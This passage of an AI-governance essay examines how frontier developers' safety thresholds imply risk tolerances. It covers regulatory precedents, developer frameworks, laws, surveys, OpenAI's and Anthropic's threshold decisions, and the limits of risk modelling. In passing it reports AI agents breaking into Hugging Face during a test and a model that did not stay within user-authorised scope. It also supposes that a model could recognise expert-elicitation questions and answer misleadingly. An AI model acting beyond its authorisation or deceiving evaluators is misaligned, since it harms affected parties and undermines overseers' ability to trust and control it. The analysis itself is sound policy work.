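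A number given as an example of a risk large enough to act on can become an unintended tolerance for smaller risks. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace regulators must show that a risk is significant before they limit it. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a reasonable person might consider a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 significant, but not a risk of 1 in a billion. He left everything in between to the regulators, who generally adopted 1 in 1,000 as their benchmark. Trade unions later complained that the regulators and some industry lawyers were treating it as a level below which risks didn't matter.

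Officials also have reasons to keep quiet about the risks they tolerate. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to declare certain radiation risks "below regulatory concern". For former nuclear sites, the proposed standard corresponded to a yearly cancer risk of about 5 in a million, or about 3.5 in 10,000 over a lifetime. The commission's existing rules for low-level waste sites already allowed a dose two and a half times as high, and people had apparently been living with that. Yet the public objected when asked to approve the lower limit, and the commission never adopted it.

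Inferring a tolerance from a series of decisions therefore also requires knowing the refusals, and the costs and number of people affected in each case. Travis and colleagues had most of this information for dozens of chemicals and still couldn't separate the regulators' attitude to risk from their attitude to cost.

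## How AI thresholds have worked in practice

Travis and colleagues had 132 decisions about cancer to examine. AI developers have reached their own thresholds only a handful of times, too few for anyone to find a pattern in the same way. But they publish their safety policies in advance, so an outsider can compare what a company promised with what it did. Its conduct should depend on whether the threshold works as a risk tolerance, a precaution or a fixed prohibition:

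| How the threshold works | If the company can't tell whether a model has reached it | If a model clearly has |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Estimates the risk and compares it with the limit | Goes ahead if safeguards bring the risk under the limit |
| Precaution | Acts as if the model had reached it | Keeps restrictions until evidence shows they are unnecessary |
| Fixed prohibition | Depends on who bears the burden of proof | Stops, whatever the safeguards |

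Commercial motives can produce the same conduct. A company may release a model because a rival has just released one, or hold it back because a scandal would cost more than a delay.

### Stopping a model or adding safeguards

The safety frameworks that AI companies promised at Seoul consist almost entirely of conditional thresholds, which a model may cross if the company adds safeguards. In some frameworks, the company also promises to stop if it cannot provide those safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored how clearly twelve developers made this promise, and none scored above 50%. OpenAI would "halt further development" at its highest capability level, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched a rival's might not count. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily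 shut down a dangerous system.

A rule that requires more protection as models improve looks like an attempt to keep risk below some level. If a better model gives each attacker ten times as much help, the company can keep the risk constant by strengthening its safeguards so that only one attacker in a hundred gets past them, instead of one in ten.

Nobody can check whether real companies do this. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they set measurable standards for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers. No company scored above 10%, and none showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a tolerance. The frameworks are structured like a risk tolerance but lack the numbers they would need to work as one.

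### What developers have written down

Stelling and colleagues also scored how fully each framework states the risk the company will accept. The first column below gives the score for describing that risk in words, the second for attaching probabilities to described scenarios, and the third for giving figures for both probability and severity. The last column gives the score for promising to stop.

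| Developer | In words | Partly in numbers | Fully in numbers | Promise to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
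| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even the few 10% scores for partial numbers are generous. Meta received one for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. It scored higher for describing its tolerance in words because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI quantified severity as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but set no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for its misalignment thresholds, which concern AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, because it considers those thresholds exploratory.

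The column of zeros is weaker evidence than it looks. Stelling and colleagues assessed only published policies, so a company with a secret figure would score zero, as would one that thinks the probability is unknowable. The criteria come from a risk-management framework that SaferAI's researchers helped write, based on industries where regulators expect a stated tolerance. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its policy.

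Companies' accounts of how they set their thresholds suggest that most never chose a numerical risk tolerance, although some could have done so privately. If they had chosen one, we might expect them to consult regulators or the public, or to explain why they accept more risk than an airline or a nuclear plant. Google DeepMind scored 10% for seeking outside guidance, and every other company scored zero. None explained any departure from other industries' norms.

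### Two laws without a probability

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets how much harm an event must cause to count as a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* summarises the law as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries, and applies to risks that are "foreseeable and material". It sets no maximum probability. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 would surely be material, but the law doesn't specify whether 1 in 100,000 would be.

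Large developers must instead publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks and which thresholds they use. California can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A precise risk tolerance would be easier to enforce than a promise to act "as appropriate", so the fines may discourage companies from publishing a precise tolerance.

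The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a tolerance. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must explain and justify how they decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this with measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk, but must allow a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards.

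The EU treats a capability tier as a criterion for acceptable risk, much as Koessler and colleagues do, but it doesn't set a probability or require developers to set one. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the Code doesn't define these methods, and experts don't agree on what they are.

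### What experts want from a threshold

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people to take their survey on thresholds, and 44% took part, though more than a quarter of those did not finish it. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the rest were other AI researchers. Respondents came in similar numbers from universities, governments, companies and civil society, but 31% lived in the United States and 16% in Britain. The results describe opinion among people close to AI policy.

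These experts supported red lines and risk thresholds about equally, but seemed to want them for different purposes. They strongly favoured examining a system more closely before deployment if it exceeded a risk threshold (1.49 on the scale from −2 to 2). They were more willing to pause development over a red line than over a capability threshold. One of the survey's most divisive questions was whether capability thresholds should decide such pauses.

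Of the 98 statements, respondents most supported the one saying that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). They were much less interested in making thresholds numerical, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed with doing so. This fits the argument that people draw lines so that others can check them. Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation with 45 participants, where one objection to risk thresholds was that nobody could agree on how to determine the probability.

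In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to give developers and governments usable thresholds despite that objection. They agree that capability tests implicitly encode risk tolerances, but think that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a broad range instead of a clear line. They therefore recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

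The way a company handles statistical uncertainty can make a threshold more cautious. Suppose a company gives a model to 100 volunteers and compares them with 100 who have only the internet. In this invented trial, 32% of the first group and 20% of the second complete a laboratory task, so the model raises success by 12 percentage points. The threshold is an increase of 20 points. The model passes if the company looks only at the average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 24 points, so the model fails if the company uses the upper end. Raman and colleagues suggest a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold like this. With the same success rates, the company would need about 230 volunteers in each group to bring the upper end below 20.

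Raman and colleagues also want thresholds well below the point of severe danger. For a model that anyone can download, they suggest stopping halfway to the ability of a human expert, because a developer can't recall such a model and users can remove its safeguards. More generally, they would put the line at a "substantial" increase in risk, meaning one that is more than detectable.

That last definition has the same weakness as the FDA's search for residues, because the result depends on how sensitive the test is. If 20% of people succeed without the model, a trial with 25 people in each group would detect an improvement only above roughly 22 percentage points. A trial with 400 in each group could detect an improvement of less than 6 points. Regulators who rely on this definition should therefore also set the size of the trial, or companies that run small trials will pass more easily.

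### OpenAI and the Critical level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

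In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to its system card, the company did this as a precaution. The burden was fairly small, since a High rating adds safeguards but doesn't stop a launch.

The Critical level was a harder test of OpenAI's framework. Stelling and colleagues had found that the framework described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. It therefore required a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI met a standard it had not yet written. Less than seven months after its first launch of a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI had a model that needed a Critical standard.

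On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later began releasing it to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyber-attacks, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cybersecurity abilities.

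A fixed prohibition would have kept Astra off the market, but OpenAI had never promised one. Its actions were broadly consistent with the framework if it had specified adequate safeguards by September. Outsiders depend heavily on the company's word for that, since OpenAI wrote the standard and decided whether Astra met it.

The August pause fits the precautionary reading, because OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it knew whether the model had reached the threshold. The September release looks more like a risk tolerance, because OpenAI knew by then that Astra was above the threshold and released it with safeguards. Its framework makes the company's leaders responsible for final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". OpenAI thus comes close to conceding the implied-tolerance argument, although the framework gives no probability for the risk its leaders accept.

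The threshold may also have mattered less than this suggests. OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls that August even without a Critical level, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release Astra. Its framework allowed it to compare its safeguards with those of competitors, so competition could influence the decision without anyone breaking a rule.

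OpenAI's leaders evidently accepted the risk of releasing Astra with those safeguards, but they might have accepted more. To find the upper limit, we would need a similar model that they refused to release. OpenAI did shelve the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But the reported reason was that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. This is a different danger from helping hackers, so the decision doesn't give an upper limit on the hacking risk OpenAI would accept.

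### Anthropic's rewrite

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on the stronger protections as a precaution. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

Anthropic also said in its Responsible Scaling Policy at that time that it would pause training more capable models if it could not provide the required protections. This was one of the closest things to a red line in any developer's framework, though it already had an exception. If a rival reached the same capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

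In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues note that this version removed the commitments to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

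Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Governments had been slow to regulate, and a single company could not achieve some of the protections the old policy required at higher levels. Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had been harder to judge than expected. Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were more informative, but stronger models had appeared by the time they finished.

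Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change partly by arguing that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If finding a model dangerous would halt the company, the staff who assess the model are under pressure not to find it dangerous. This is a serious objection to fixed prohibitions that companies enforce on themselves, but a much weaker one to a treaty with independent inspectors, whose jobs don't depend on the company's next model.

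Uncertainty led Anthropic to add safeguards in 2025, but in 2026 it contributed to the company's decision to drop a promise to stop. The difference may be that adding safeguards to a harmless model wastes some money and annoys some users, while a company that halts could lose its place in the industry. A company that follows a precautionary rule only until the losses grow too large is weighing those losses against the danger, which requires some view of how large the danger is.

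The argument about rivals can be sincere and still involve a risk tolerance. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000. If Anthropic paused, its customers would move to a less careful company and raise that company's risk by 6 in 10,000, so the pause would increase total risk by 1 in 10,000. But if the move added only 2 in 10,000, the pause would reduce total risk by 3 in 10,000. Anthropic's case for continuing depends on estimates of figures like these. A company that simply wanted the revenue could make the same case, so we can't tell from the rewrite alone which motive was stronger.

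In June Anthropic assessed a model close to one of the new policy's thresholds. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Yet Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

Mythos 5 is a real counterpart to the model that scores 59 in the invented treaty. Anthropic placed it below CB-2 while acknowledging that it could give dangerous people significant help. We can infer that CB-2 lies above at least some significant help to capable groups, but not how probable a catastrophe is, because Anthropic didn't put a number on "significantly" and the risk also depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards work. Independent checks of such judgements are valuable because a company that must provide stronger protections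 above CB-2 has a reason to find that its model is below it.

By November Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research was just as hard to judge, because METR's estimate fell so close to it.

### Thresholds that disappeared

Other developers have changed their lines with less explanation. A draft of xAI's framework, published in February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. If the thresholds had been fixed prohibitions, xAI would have kept them after a model crossed them. xAI may have learned that they were badly chosen, but it gave outsiders no way to tell whether it removed them for that reason or because they were inconvenient.

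Google DeepMind also made one of its lines vaguer. Version 2.0 of its framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in research. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration compared with historical rates. It also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

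Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public policy while improving its internal practice. Either way, a vaguer line is a problem because outsiders can't infer a risk tolerance from it or check whether the company has obeyed it. Anthropic at least published its reasons for removing the pause, so people could dispute them.

### Guarantees for some events, probabilities for the rest

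Chloé Touzet and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2025. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, they would require deterministic guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and use probabilities for other risks. A deterministic guarantee means that the design rules out an event, as long as the assumptions behind the guarantee hold. For example, mechanical interlocking on railways physically prevents a signaller from clearing two trains onto the same stretch of track.

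A limit of zero would work best where engineers can rule out the risk entirely. They could keep an AI system from launching a missile by leaving it unconnected to the launch equipment. They could not guarantee that nobody will ever cause a pandemic, because people could do that without AI. A developer can at most guarantee something about its own system, for example that it cannot operate a machine that makes DNA. The system's advice might still help a person use such a machine, and somebody has to decide how high a probability of that is acceptable.

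Developers are still far from offering such guarantees. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had proved its protections sufficient for its own thresholds. Amazon came closest, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its security measures. Protections against loss of control, where a guarantee might matter most, scored lowest of the frameworks' safety measures, with a median of 6%.

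The other half of the proposal depends on how good the probability estimates are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop with 22 experts and gives several reasons why these estimates remain poor. Records of cyber-attacks rarely show whether AI contributed. As more attackers use AI, it also becomes harder to know how well they would have done without it, which is the baseline analysts need to measure how much a model helps.

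Expert opinion can fill some of these gaps, but few people understand both AI and, say, how pathogens are produced. Some researchers therefore ask language models to act as experts. This is cheap, and the answers sometimes resemble those of humans. But it relies on the same kind of system whose danger is being estimated, and a more capable system might have learned to recognise such questions and give misleading answers.

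Analysts also tend to assume that the steps of an attack are independent, which can lead them to greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model gives an attacker an average chance of 50% at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But abilities tend to improve together. Suppose instead that the model is equally likely to give the attacker a 90% chance at every step or a 10% chance at every step. The average at each step is still 50%, but the whole attack now succeeds about 30% of the time. Analysts could account for these correlations, but the number of pairs of parameters to consider rises from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

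The workshop paper still argues for more quantitative modelling. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI helped to write both this paper and the assessment of the twelve developers, so the two works are not independent arguments for using numbers. But the paper acknowledges that an estimate may be good enough for one purpose and not for another. A rough estimate can show which safeguard to build first, but a risk threshold needs an upper limit on the danger. Current methods may give something closer to a lower limit, because analysts can model only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

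Suppose analysts model three kinds of attack and find a combined yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, against a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, so the AI system appears to pass. If those attacks make up only a quarter of the total risk, the total is 1 in 500 and the system should have failed. The analysts don't know what share of the risk they have missed. They could reserve part of the tolerance for it, much as aviation regulators divided theirs among a hundred assumed kinds of failure, but the size of that reserve would be a judgement too.
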